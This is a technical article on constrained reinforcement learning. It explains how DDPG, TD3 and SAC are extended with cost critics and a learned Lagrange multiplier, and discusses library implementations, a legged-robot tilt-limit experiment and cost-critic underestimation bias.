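# Off-policy Lagrangian actor-critics: SAC, TD3 and DDPG with learned cost constraints

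## Constrained reinforcement learning and the three base algorithms

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions that earn as much reward as possible. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a cost and a limit on how much of it the program may incur. A walking robot, for instance, may earn reward for forward speed and incur a cost each time its torso tips past a set angle. Off-policy Lagrangian actor-critics are one way of learning under such a limit. Each starts from one of three algorithms for continuous control (DDPG, TD3 or SAC) and adds a network that predicts cost and a learned weight that sets how heavily predicted cost counts against reward. The basic versions are called DDPG-Lag, TD3-Lag and SAC-Lag. Researchers still build on them. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026), for example, uses SAC-Lag and TD3-Lag as the starting points for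 its method.

These algorithms are attractive because they use data efficiently. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) describes SAC-Lag as more sample-efficient than Constrained Policy Optimization, an early method that learns only from its current policy's data. It also cautions that SAC-Lag, like other off-policy methods, has biased value estimates and lacks formal safety guarantees. The efficiency and much of the bias both come from how these algorithms learn from stored data.

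### The constrained problem

At each time step $t$, the program, or agent, observes a state $s_t$ (say, joint angles and velocities) and takes an action $a_t$ (motor torques). The environment returns a reward $r$, a cost $c$ and the next state. A policy $\pi$ maps each state to a probability distribution over actions or, if it is deterministic, to a single action. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards and costs. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

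Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) as an ordinary decision problem of this kind plus one or more cost functions, each with its own limit. With a single cost, and with $r_t$ and $c_t$ standing for the reward and cost at step $t$, the expected discounted totals are

$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\big], \qquad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[c_0 + \gamma c_1 + \gamma^2 c_2 + \cdots\big],$$

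and the problem is

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

where $d$ is the cost limit.

This constraint limits only the average cost per episode, so a policy that incurs no cost in nine episodes and ten times the limit in the tenth still satisfies it. It also doesn't apply to the policies the agent tries before the final one. Achiam and colleagues had to design a separate algorithm to nearly satisfy the constraint at every training iteration.

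### The Lagrangian and the multiplier

The simplest approach is to subtract a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward and run an ordinary algorithm on the result, but the multiple is hard to choose. In the simulated-robot experiments of *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), tasks that offered more reward needed a larger penalty before the policy met the constraint. Reward also grows during training, so a penalty large enough for the end of training may outweigh the reward at the start, and the policy may settle early on safe but useless behavior.

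The Lagrangian method learns the multiple instead. It introduces a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ and the function

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big).$$

For a fixed policy, the minimum of $L$ over $\lambda$ depends on whether the policy respects the limit. If it does, the bracket is zero or negative, so $L$ is lowest at $\lambda = 0$, where it equals the reward $J_r$. If the policy breaks the limit, $L$ decreases without bound as $\lambda$ grows. Maximising this minimum over policies is therefore equivalent to solving the original constrained problem.

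Practical algorithms swap the order and look for the $\lambda$ that minimises the maximum over policies. In general, this gives only an upper bound on the achievable reward. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) cites a 2019 proof by Paternain and colleagues that the gap between the bound and the achievable reward is zero for CMDPs, and concludes that the method reaches the optimal policy given infinite data. Real runs have finite data, and a neural network trained by gradient steps may not find the best policy for a given $\lambda$. The result is therefore a reason to try the method, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular run will reach the optimal policy.

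With $\lambda$ held fixed, the inner problem is familiar. The term $\lambda d$ is a constant, and what remains is ordinary reinforcement learning on the reward $r - \lambda c$. With the policy held fixed, the slope of $L$ in $\lambda$ is $-(J_c - d)$, so a step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ gives

$$\lambda \leftarrow \big[\lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big]_+ ,$$

where the subscript replaces any negative result with zero. The algorithm alternates between the two: improve the policy, then adjust $\lambda$. The second step carries the name dual ascent, because the usual textbook form minimises a loss and so climbs in $\lambda$. As *CSPO* (2026) puts it, $\lambda$ accumulates constraint violation over the iterations.

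A problem with one variable shows the alternation at work. Let the whole policy be a single number $x$, a robot's speed, with reward $6x - x^2$, cost $x$ and limit $d = 2$. Without the limit the best speed is 3, for a reward of 9. With it the best speed is 2, for a reward of 8. The Lagrangian is $6x - x^2 - \lambda(x - 2)$, and setting its slope in $x$ to zero gives $x = 3 - \lambda/2$. Starting from $\lambda = 0$ with $\eta = 1$:

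| Round | $\lambda$ | Best $x$ | Reward | Cost above limit | New $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 8.75 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 8.44 | 0.25 | 1.75 |

The distance to the solution, $\lambda = 2$ and $x = 2$, halves each round. Every speed along the way exceeds the limit because $\lambda$ starts too low and only a violation can raise it. With a step size of $\eta = 4$, the multiplier instead alternates forever between 0 and 4, and the speed between 3 and 1.

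The final $\lambda$ measures how much reward a small increase in the permitted cost would add, which near the solution is about twice the increase. Optimisation slides from Carnegie Mellon University describe the multiplier as the price of a shared resource, which rises when users take too much, falls when they take too little and never drops below zero. The slides also note that dual ascent needs strong conditions to converge.

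Unlike in the toy example, the algorithm can't solve for the best policy at each $\lambda$ in practice, so it takes one or a few gradient steps on the policy before updating $\lambda$. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* handles this by making the value estimate learn fastest, the policy more slowly and $\lambda$ slowest, so that the policy has mostly adapted to the current $\lambda$ before it changes.

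The best policy in a CMDP may also have to randomise. If one action brings reward 1 and cost 1, another brings neither, and the limit on expected cost is 0.5, the best policy chooses each with probability 0.5. Yet the first action is strictly better for any $\lambda$ below 1, and the second for any $\lambda$ above 1. Altman's 1999 book on CMDPs devotes several sections to the number of randomisations an optimal policy needs. The need to randomise matters for DDPG and TD3, whose policies are deterministic.

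### Learning values from stored experience

An actor-critic algorithm trains a policy network, the actor, alongside a network that predicts how well actions turn out, the critic. The critic approximates the Q-function. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. It obeys the Bellman equation, which ties the value of one step to the value of the next:

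$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma\, Q^\pi(s',a')\big], \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s').$$

Training turns this equation into a regression problem. For a recorded transition $(s,a,r,s')$, the algorithm computes a Bellman target $y = r + \gamma Q(s',a')$ and adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between its prediction and $y$. If the reward is 1, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the next-step estimate is 50, the target is 50.5. A prediction of 48 is 2.5 too low, so the update raises it slightly.

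The critic's own guesses thus feed into the targets that train it, and errors can chase one another upward. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, found direct training of this kind unstable in many environments. They adapted a remedy from earlier work on Atari games: a target network, which is a slow copy of the trained network that serves only to compute $y$. After each update its weights $\theta'$ move a small fraction $\tau$ of the way toward the trained weights $\theta$:

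$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\theta + (1-\tau)\theta'.$$

At $\tau = 0.005$, the usual setting in TD3 and SAC, the copy closes half of a fixed gap in about 140 updates. Lillicrap and colleagues used 0.001. They needed slow copies of both actor and critic to train consistently without divergence, and accepted that the delay might slow learning.

The transitions come from a replay buffer, which held the latest million in their experiments. At each time step the algorithm draws a random batch from the buffer and updates the networks on it. Random draws break up the correlation between neighbouring moments of one episode. More importantly here, the buffer lets the algorithm use each transition many times. A transition remains usable even if an older policy chose its action, because the Bellman target needs only the starting state, the action taken and the environment's response, and the next action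 $a'$ comes from the policy now in training. However, the buffer holds the states that older policies visited, so the critic gets little training on states that only the newest policy reaches.

On-policy algorithms lack this freedom because their updates average over the current policy's behaviour, so the data go stale once the policy changes. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) names this as one cause of poor sample efficiency, since on-policy algorithms such as TRPO, PPO and A3C require new samples for nearly every policy update. By default, SAC makes one update per environment step on a batch of 256, so each transition is used in about 256 updates on average.

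How much this saves in practice depends on the comparison. Haarnoja and colleagues used SAC to train a three-fingered robotic hand to turn a valve. Learning from the valve's position took 3 hours, compared with 7.4 hours for PPO on the same task in an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. Haarnoja and colleagues also taught the Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, to walk in 160,000 steps, or about two hours. Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, later needed about 60,000 steps per walking policy on a Minitaur, also with SAC. They credit the difference to updating the policy at every step the robot took, whereas the earlier system updated it asynchronously between episodes. Their system also differed in its task scheduling and had a safety constraint, and they did not isolate the effect, but the result suggests that how often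 an algorithm learns from its buffer matters as well as having one.

### DDPG

If the critic knows the value of every action, the obvious policy is to take the best one. With real-valued actions that requires a search at every time step, and chopping the range into pieces does not help much. Lillicrap and colleagues point out that an arm with seven joints and only three settings per joint already has 2,187 possible actions. Their algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), trains an actor $\mu_\theta(s)$ to output a good action directly. The gradient for the actor runs through the critic:

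$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}\;\nabla_\theta\,\mu_\theta(s)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the replay buffer. The first factor is the slope of the critic's prediction as the action changes, and the second is the change in the actor's output as its weights change. If the critic predicts that slightly more torque would bring more reward in some state, the update makes the actor apply slightly more torque there. No observed reward enters this update directly, so whatever the critic gets wrong passes straight into the policy. The constrained versions add predicted cost, weighted by $\lambda$, to the same update.

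DDPG's actor is deterministic, so the algorithm adds random noise to its actions while gathering data in order to explore. The learning rule does not depend on how the actions were chosen, so the designer can pick noise that suits the task. Lillicrap and colleagues used noise that drifts smoothly over time, which suits bodies with momentum, and solved more than 20 simulated physics tasks with one set of hyperparameters. But DDPG proved fragile. In tests by Haarnoja and colleagues, it made no progress on a simulated four-legged "Ant" or on either of two simulated humanoids.

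### TD3

Part of that fragility comes from overestimation. An actor trained to maximize the critic's predictions tends to find actions that the critic overrates, and the Bellman target then spreads the inflated values to earlier states. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved that overestimation occurs in deterministic actor-critics under mild assumptions. They also compared DDPG's average value prediction over 10,000 states with the returns from 1,000 episodes of the same policy, and found that the predictions were clearly too high on two walking tasks.

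Their algorithm, twin delayed DDPG (TD3), makes three changes. It trains two critics side by side and uses the smaller prediction in the target for both:

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i=1,2} Q_{\theta'_i}\big(s',\,\mu_{\theta'}(s') + \epsilon\big).$$

The second change, target smoothing, adds the noise $\epsilon$, a small Gaussian perturbation clipped to a narrow range. The noise forces similar actions to have similar values, so the actor cannot exploit a narrow spurious peak in the critic. The last change is to delay updates to the actor and the target networks, which happen once for every two critic updates, so that the critics' predictions can improve before the actor is updated with them.

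Taking the minimum of the two critics' predictions can underestimate value. Fujimoto and colleagues consider this far preferable to overestimation, since the actor avoids actions that look bad, so the error does not spread through the policy. Their argument holds for reward but not for cost, because underestimating an action's cost makes the action look more attractive.

They also removed each change in turn and recorded the average return over the last ten evaluations of a million-step run, across ten runs:

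| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| Without the twin minimum | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Without delayed updates | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
| Without target smoothing | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |

Taking the minimum over twin critics accounts for most of TD3's improvement on Walker2d and Ant, but it seems to lower performance slightly on HalfCheetah. The other two changes matter mainly on Hopper. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 thesis, still builds on TD3 and notes that none of the leading actor-critic methods has consistently beaten the others.

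### SAC and its temperature

Soft actor-critic (SAC) keeps the replay buffer and the critic but makes the policy random by design. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, introduced it in January 2018, and their December paper of the same year gave it the form now in common use. The objective adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out the policy's choices are:

$$\max_\pi \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big], \qquad \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s)) = -\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

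The temperature $\alpha$ sets how much randomness is worth in units of reward. The bonus keeps the policy exploring, and where several actions look equally good the policy spreads its probability among them. It enters the critic's target too, which becomes

$$y = r + \gamma\Big(\min_{i=1,2} Q_{\theta'_i}(s',a') - \alpha\log\pi(a'\mid s')\Big), \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot\mid s').$$

SAC takes the twin critics and their minimum from TD3, but it also uses the minimum in the actor's update, where TD3 uses only the first critic. The SAC actor outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian, samples an action from it and squashes the action into the permitted range. The sample is a smooth function of the network's outputs and independent noise, so the gradient can pass through the critic into the actor, as in DDPG. The actor minimises $\mathbb{E}[\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s) - \min_i Q_{\theta_i}(s,a)]$ over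 states from the buffer.

The teams that developed TD3 and SAC report conflicting results on which algorithm is better. Fujimoto and colleagues report a best average return of 4,372 for TD3 on Ant against 655 for SAC. Haarnoja and colleagues report that SAC matches TD3 and the other baselines on easier tasks and beats them by a large margin on harder ones. Fujimoto and colleagues used an earlier version of SAC without the automatic temperature, and each team had more practice with its own method, so neither ranking is strong evidence.

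Choosing $\alpha$ by hand is awkward for the same reason that choosing a fixed penalty on cost is. The right value depends on the size of the rewards, which differs between tasks and changes as the policy improves. Haarnoja and colleagues solved the problem with the same tool. They required the policy's average entropy to stay at or above a target $\bar{\mathcal{H}}$, wrote down the Lagrangian and found that the temperature is the multiplier of that constraint. Its loss is

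$$J(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\big[-\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s) - \alpha\bar{\mathcal{H}}\big],$$

and a gradient step with step size $\eta_\alpha$ gives

$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha + \eta_\alpha\big(\bar{\mathcal{H}} - \mathcal{H}(\pi)\big),$$

with $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ now standing for the average entropy over the sampled states. When the policy becomes more predictable than the target allows, $\alpha$ rises and randomness earns more. When it is more random than necessary, $\alpha$ falls. Because the constraint concerns an average, the policy can stay nearly deterministic in states with one clearly good action and vary more elsewhere.

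The default target entropy is minus the number of action dimensions, for example −6 for HalfCheetah. The entropy of a continuous variable can be negative. In one dimension, −1 is the entropy of a uniform distribution over an interval about 0.37 wide, when the full range of the action is 2. Haarnoja and colleagues acknowledge that the convergence theory for such alternating updates assumes convexity, which neural networks lack, but report that the scheme worked across all their environments without per-task tuning.

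SAC's temperature $\alpha$ is easier to adjust than a cost multiplier $\lambda$. The update for $\alpha$ uses $\log\pi(a\mid s)$, which SAC can compute from the policy network at any state in the buffer. This takes little compute and is exact apart from sampling noise. The update for $\lambda$ uses the policy's total future cost, which the algorithm has to estimate from complete episodes or a second critic.

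## Adding a cost critic and a multiplier to SAC, TD3 and DDPG

The actor needs a cost critic even if the multiplier is updated using cost totals from complete episodes. A total of 60 over a thousand actions does not show which actions to change, or in which direction. The actor's update requires the gradient of predicted future cost with respect to the action, which the cost critic provides.

Separate reward and cost critics predict quantities that do not contain $\lambda$, so the actor can weigh their predictions with the newest $\lambda$ straight away. If a single critic were trained on $r - \lambda c$, each change in $\lambda$ during training would make its predictions out of date, and it would take many updates to correct them.

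### One training step

The three algorithms share one training loop. OmniSafe (2023), an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, writes the loop once, in its DDPG class. Its TD3 and SAC classes replace only the parts that differ, and the Lagrangian versions add $\lambda$. In outline:

```text
for each environment step:
    choose a with the current policy (DDPG and TD3 add noise)
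    store (s, a, r, c, s', e) in the replay buffer
    draw a random batch from the buffer
    reward critic(s): one gradient step toward the target y_r
    cost critic: one gradient step toward the target y_c
    every k-th time:
        actor: one gradient step on its loss, divided by 1 + λ
        SAC only: one gradient step on α
        move the target networks toward the trained ones
    if the warm-up has ended:
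        λ ← max(0, λ + η (measured cost − d))
```

Here $e$ is 1 if the step ended the episode in a terminal state, such as a fall, and 0 otherwise. In the original algorithms, $k$ is 1 for DDPG and 2 for TD3. OmniSafe's settings also allow several environment steps, or several batches, per pass through the loop. At the start, the agent takes random actions and only fills the buffer.

The buffer needs only one extra number per transition, the cost $c$. Because $c$ doesn't depend on the current policy or $\lambda$, old transitions are as usable for training the cost critic as for training the reward critic.

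The reward critics learn as they would without a constraint. Each minimises the squared error

$$L(\theta_i) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[(Q_{\theta_i}(s,a) - y_r)^2\big], \qquad y_r = r + \gamma(1-e)\,V_r(s'),$$

where $V_r(s')$ stands for the next-step value that each algorithm computes in its own way. The cost critic $Q_\psi$, with a target network $Q_{\psi'}$, has a loss of the same form:

$$L(\psi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[(Q_\psi(s,a) - y_c)^2\big], \qquad y_c = c + \gamma(1-e)\,V_c(s').$$

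The factor $(1-e)$ sets the predicted future cost to zero when a fall ends the episode, so training can favor falling early unless the fall itself incurs a cost or loses enough reward.

In OmniSafe the next-step values are:

| Algorithm | $V_r(s')$, for reward | $V_c(s')$, for cost |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG-Lag | $Q_{\theta'}(s',\mu(s'))$ | $Q_{\psi'}(s',\mu(s'))$ |
| TD3-Lag | $\min_i Q_{\theta'_i}(s',\mu_{\theta'}(s')+\epsilon)$ | $Q_{\psi'}(s',\mu(s'))$ |
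| SAC-Lag | $\min_i Q_{\theta'_i}(s',a') - \alpha\log\pi(a'\mid s')$, with $a'$ sampled from $\pi$ | $Q_{\psi'}(s',\bar{a}')$, with $\bar{a}'$ the policy's deterministic action |

The cost column hardly changes because OmniSafe's TD3 and SAC classes override DDPG's reward-critic update but inherit its cost-critic update. TD3-Lag therefore applies TD3's safeguards (twin critics, smoothing noise and a slowly updated copy of the actor) only to the reward estimate. Its cost target uses a single critic and takes the next action from the current actor.

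In OmniSafe's SAC-Lag, the reward target uses a next action sampled from the policy, but the inherited cost update uses the actor's deterministic output, the centre of its distribution. The cost critic therefore estimates the cost of taking one action and then following the policy without randomness. This is the right estimate for a robot that will later run that way. But if random deviations often carry the robot into a hazard while it gathers data, the estimate omits the cost of deviations after that first action. The cost target also correctly has no entropy bonus, because the limit applies to cost and not to randomness.

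Using one cost critic with two reward critics is common, and Liu and colleagues describe SAC-Lag this way. Copying the reward side exactly, by taking the smaller of two cost predictions, would do harm because that prediction is more likely to be too low. A single cost critic avoids this problem but has no built-in correction for predictions that are too high or too low. FSRL, another library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, instead gives its SAC-Lag two cost critics as well as two reward critics.

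### The three actor losses

After the critics, the actor takes its step. Without the division by $1+\lambda$, the losses are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{DDPG-Lag:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[-Q_{\theta}(s,\mu(s)) + \lambda\,Q_\psi(s,\mu(s))\big] \\
\text{TD3-Lag:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[-Q_{\theta_1}(s,\mu(s)) + \lambda\,Q_\psi(s,\mu(s))\big] \\
\text{SAC-Lag:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\big[\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s) - \min_{i=1,2} Q_{\theta_i}(s,a) + \lambda\,Q_\psi(s,a)\big]
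\end{aligned}
$$

DDPG-Lag and TD3-Lag evaluate one deterministic action per state and have no entropy term. Their actor losses have the same form, but they train the reward critics differently and update the actor at different frequencies. SAC-Lag evaluates a sampled action, adds an entropy term and uses the smaller of its two reward critics' predictions.

The cost limit $d$ appears in none of the three actor objectives, because $\lambda d$ is constant with respect to the actor's parameters and has zero gradient. Whether the limit is 5 or 500 therefore affects the actor only through $\lambda$.

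An implementation of these algorithms based on OmniSafe's documentation page *Lagrange Algorithms* will differ from the library's code. The page gives all three the same loss, $\lambda$ times a cost value minus a reward value, and defines the reward value as the smaller output of two reward critics. Only the SAC-Lag code takes this minimum. The TD3-Lag code uses the first of its two reward critics, and the DDPG class, which DDPG-Lag builds on, sets the number of reward critics to one.

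For TD3, the code is more reliable than the documentation. Like the original algorithm, it trains the actor on the first critic alone, and Liu and colleagues describe TD3's actor update the same way. The documentation uses identical wording for all three algorithms, so a developer probably wrote it for SAC-Lag and copied it. Even for SAC-Lag, the documented loss omits the entropy term that the OmniSafe code includes. All three documented losses also omit the division by $1+\lambda$, which the same page shows for the on-policy algorithm PPO-Lag.

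FSRL has a similar but smaller discrepancy. The documentation for its SAC-Lag agent gives a default temperature of 0.005, but the code sets it to 0.002. The value matters only if the user turns off automatic tuning. None of these discrepancies is serious on its own, but they mean that the names "SAC-Lag" and "TD3-Lag" don't fully describe what a researcher ran, and that results from two libraries may differ because the algorithms differ.

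### An actor update with numbers, and the division by $1+\lambda$

Let the action be a single number, a motor's torque, and let the actor currently choose 0.5 in some state. Near that action, the reward critic's prediction rises by 4 per unit of torque and the cost critic's by 2. In DDPG-Lag or TD3-Lag, the slope of the actor loss, after the division, is

$$\frac{-4 + 2\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

A real update changes the actor's weights and moves the action only indirectly. If the action moved directly, with a step size of 0.05, the results would be:

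| $\lambda$ | Weight on reward | Weight on cost | Slope of the loss | New torque | New torque without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | −2 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.83 | +1 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

The actor increases the torque at the low multiplier, which raises both reward and cost, and reduces it at the high one. The direction changes at $\lambda = 2$, where the two slopes cancel.

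The division does not move that turning point. It scales the whole loss by one positive number, so for a given $\lambda$ it changes neither the direction of the gradient nor the policy that minimises the loss. It also does not affect the critics or the update of $\lambda$. It does shorten the step, because the loss becomes a weighted average with weights $1/(1+\lambda)$ on reward and $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ on cost, so a very large $\lambda$ cannot make the step arbitrarily long. Without the division, the torque at $\lambda = 5$ would drop by 0.3 instead of 0.05, and the drop would keep growing with $\lambda$. In SAC-Lag the entropy term shrinks along with the reward term, so $\alpha$ still sets the weight of entropy relative to reward, while both terms lose weight relative to cost.

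How much the division helps depends on the optimiser. Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so a constant factor in front of the loss nearly cancels out, and the division matters mainly while $\lambda$ is changing quickly. OmniSafe also has an option for gradient clipping, which shortens any actor gradient above a set length. Without the division, gradients would exceed that length more often when $\lambda$ is high.

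The rescaling is optional in FSRL and on by default. FSRL credits it to an algorithm in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020). OmniSafe's three Lagrangian actor losses always include it.

In the same example, an error in the cost critic's slope affects the actor, but a constant offset does not. Adding 10 to every cost prediction would leave both updates unchanged, because the slope would still be 2. But if the critic's slope were 0.5 instead of the true 2, the slope of the loss at $\lambda = 5$ would be $(-4 + 2.5)/6 = -0.25$, and the actor would increase the torque when it should reduce it.

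### Updating the multiplier

The last operation in the loop is the update of $\lambda$. OmniSafe minimises

$$J(\lambda) = -\lambda\,(\hat{J}_c - d),$$

where $\hat{J}_c$ is the average cost of recent training episodes, and then clips $\lambda$ to zero from below and, if the user wants, to a maximum from above. Liu and colleagues write the loss with the cost critic's prediction in place of the measured average, a choice with consequences of its own.

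OmniSafe's SAC-Lag has two multipliers, the temperature $\alpha$ and the cost multiplier $\lambda$. It stores the logarithm of $\alpha$, so $\alpha$ can become very small but never reaches zero. It stores $\lambda$ directly, so $\lambda$ falls to exactly zero if the policy stays under the cost limit for long enough, and cost then no longer affects the actor's loss.

The documentation gives plain gradient descent as the rule for $\lambda$, but the code passes the gradient to whichever optimiser the user names, and this choice can greatly change how fast $\lambda$ grows. In the benchmark on OmniSafe's *Off-Policy Algorithms* page, SAC without a constraint incurs a cost of about 982 per episode on a speed-limited HalfCheetah, which exceeds the limit of 25 by about 957. If the violation stayed that large, plain gradient descent with $\eta = 10^{-5}$ would add about 0.0096 to $\lambda$ per update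 and bring it from 0 to 1 in about 105 updates. Adam's steps depend very little on the size of a steady gradient, so it would add about 0.00001 per update and need about 100,000 updates. With Adam, a violation of 1 would raise $\lambda$ about as fast as a violation of 957.

A learning rate of $10^{-5}$ for the multiplier $\lambda$ is realistic. Liu and colleagues, who kept OmniSafe's training settings separate from those of their own method, used it on speed-limit tasks and $5 \times 10^{-7}$ on navigation tasks. Those rates are 30 and 10 times smaller than the actor's on the same tasks, which fits the ordering in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, where $\lambda$ is updated most slowly. The right rate is hard to choose in advance. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* page warns that a large initial $\lambda$ or a large learning rate can reduce reward, and that small values can cause violations.

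OmniSafe also keeps $\lambda$ fixed during a warm-up. The code counts epochs from zero and updates $\lambda$ only once the count exceeds the warm-up setting, so a setting of 10 keeps $\lambda$ fixed for 11 epochs, or 22,000 environment steps at the default epoch length of 2,000. During the warm-up, the actor trains with the initial $\lambda$, which was 0.001 or 0 in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. At these values, the actor trains with almost no constraint.

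The warm-up is probably meant to let both critics learn something before cost has much weight, and to keep an early penalty from outweighing the reward. However, the actor may spend those epochs learning to exceed the limit. This wastes some training in a simulator, and on a physical robot it also means real violations during the warm-up.

### Learning to walk under a tilt limit

Ha and colleagues ran such an algorithm on a real Minitaur robot. They wanted to limit falls because a fall could damage the servo motors, and standing up again took more than 12 seconds, longer than a whole training episode. Liu and colleagues cite this study, together with a 2019 benchmark by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, as a source of SAC-Lag and TD3-Lag.

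They did not put a cost on the fall itself. At every step they measured how far the robot's torso was from tipping too far:

$$f(s) = \min\big(15^\circ - \lvert\text{pitch}\rvert,\; 30^\circ - \lvert\text{roll}\rvert\big),$$

where pitch is the forward or backward tilt and roll the sideways tilt. The constraint requires the expected margin $f$ to be at least zero. In CMDP terms, the cost is $-f$ and the limit is zero. This gives the critic a graded signal at every step, so it can learn that the robot is becoming unstable well before a fall. But safe moments can also pay for unsafe ones. With the roll small, a step at 25° of pitch has a margin of −10°, and a step at 5° has a margin of +10°, so together they satisfy the constraint on average.

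The signs in the losses reverse because a high margin is good. A second critic $S$ predicts future margin, and the actor minimises $-Q - \lambda S$ plus SAC's entropy term. The multiplier minimises the average of $\lambda f$ over states from the replay buffer, so it rises when the average margin is negative and falls when it is positive. The algorithm learns two multipliers by the same method, $\alpha$ for entropy and $\lambda$ for tilt. The published algorithm has no warm-up and updates $\lambda$ at every environment step.

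The robot weighed about 7 kg and had eight motors. The policy received the motor angles, the readings of a motion sensor and its own previous actions over the last six time steps, and sent new target angles about 50 times a second. Training took two gradient steps for each control step. Ha and colleagues smoothed the commands with a low-pass filter to protect the motors from jerky exploration.

The robot also had to stay inside its training area. Before each episode, a scheduler chose a task that would carry the robot back toward the centre, such as walking backward when it stood near the front edge. Each task had its own actor, critics, buffer and $\lambda$. A hand-designed controller stood the robot up after a fall.

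On flat ground, two of three training runs for forward and backward walking needed no human help, and the third needed two manual resets when the robot got stuck in a corner. The earlier Minitaur system by Haarnoja and colleagues needed hundreds of interventions in one run. When turning left and right were added, the new system learned all four policies in a total of 320,000 steps. It also learned to walk forward and backward on a soft mattress in 200,000 steps (5.5 hours) and on doormats with crevices in 150,000 steps (4.5 hours). Those runs needed 20 to 30 manual resets, which Ha and colleagues attributed mostly to the smaller training areas.

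These hardware results are evidence for the whole system, and much of the saving in human effort must come from the scheduler and the stand-up controller. To isolate the effect of the constraint, Ha and colleagues ran simulations with five random seeds per method. The simulated robot fell about 40 times in training before SAC with the learned $\lambda$ produced a successful policy, compared with over 100 falls for SAC without a safety term.

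They also tried SAC with fixed penalties in the reward. The learned multiplier removed more than half of the falls, but the best fixed weight they found, 1.0, led to even fewer. A weight of 100 was excessive and showed how strongly safety and reward can conflict. The weight of 1.0 may have done better partly because a fixed penalty applies in full from the first step, whereas $\lambda$ needs time to reach a useful value. The comparison is also indirect, since the constraint limits average tilt and the experiment counted falls. A policy can keep its average tilt within the limit and still fall sometimes.

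Ha and colleagues defend the learned multiplier by arguing that tuning a penalty weight on a physical robot is impractical. Their results support this, since a search that included a weight of zero would have caused over 100 falls at that setting alone, more than twice the total for a run with a learned $\lambda$. An accurate simulator would make it possible to tune the weight without risk, but Ha and colleagues built their system for surfaces such as the mattress and the doormats, which are difficult to simulate.

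## Why the cost critic predicts too little cost

Every cost critic trained on limited data mispredicts the cost of some actions. Training moves the actor toward actions with low predicted cost, whether they are safe or the critic underestimates their cost. The critic's predictions can therefore be too low for the actions the policy takes, even if its errors average zero over all actions.

### Choosing among noisy predictions

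Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, consider a critic whose prediction is the true cost plus noise $\epsilon_a$ that averages zero for each action. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_a\,(Q_c(s,a)+\epsilon_a)\big] \le \min_a Q_c(s,a).$$

The lowest prediction can't exceed the prediction for the action with the lowest true cost, which equals that true cost on average. Whenever noise pushes another action's prediction below that one, the minimum is lower, so on average it underestimates the lowest true cost.

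Suppose a policy can choose among ten actions in some state, each with a true future cost of 20, and the cost limit is 15. The critic's predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 5. If all ten actions have the same predicted reward, the actor chooses the one with the lowest predicted cost at any positive $\lambda$. The lowest of the ten predictions averages about 12.3, so the chosen action appears to be 2.7 under the limit when its true cost is 5 over. An algorithm that updates $\lambda$ from the critic's prediction would lower $\lambda$ when it should raise it.

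A larger batch does not remove this bias, because averaging over more states only reduces the scatter. Over 256 such states, the average of the lowest predictions would usually lie within 0.4 of 12.3.

The bias also depends on $\lambda$. Let the reward predictions be as noisy as the cost predictions, again around equal true values, and let the actor choose the action with the highest predicted reward minus $\lambda$ times predicted cost:

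| $\lambda$ | Average predicted cost of the chosen action (true cost 20) | Average overestimate of its reward |
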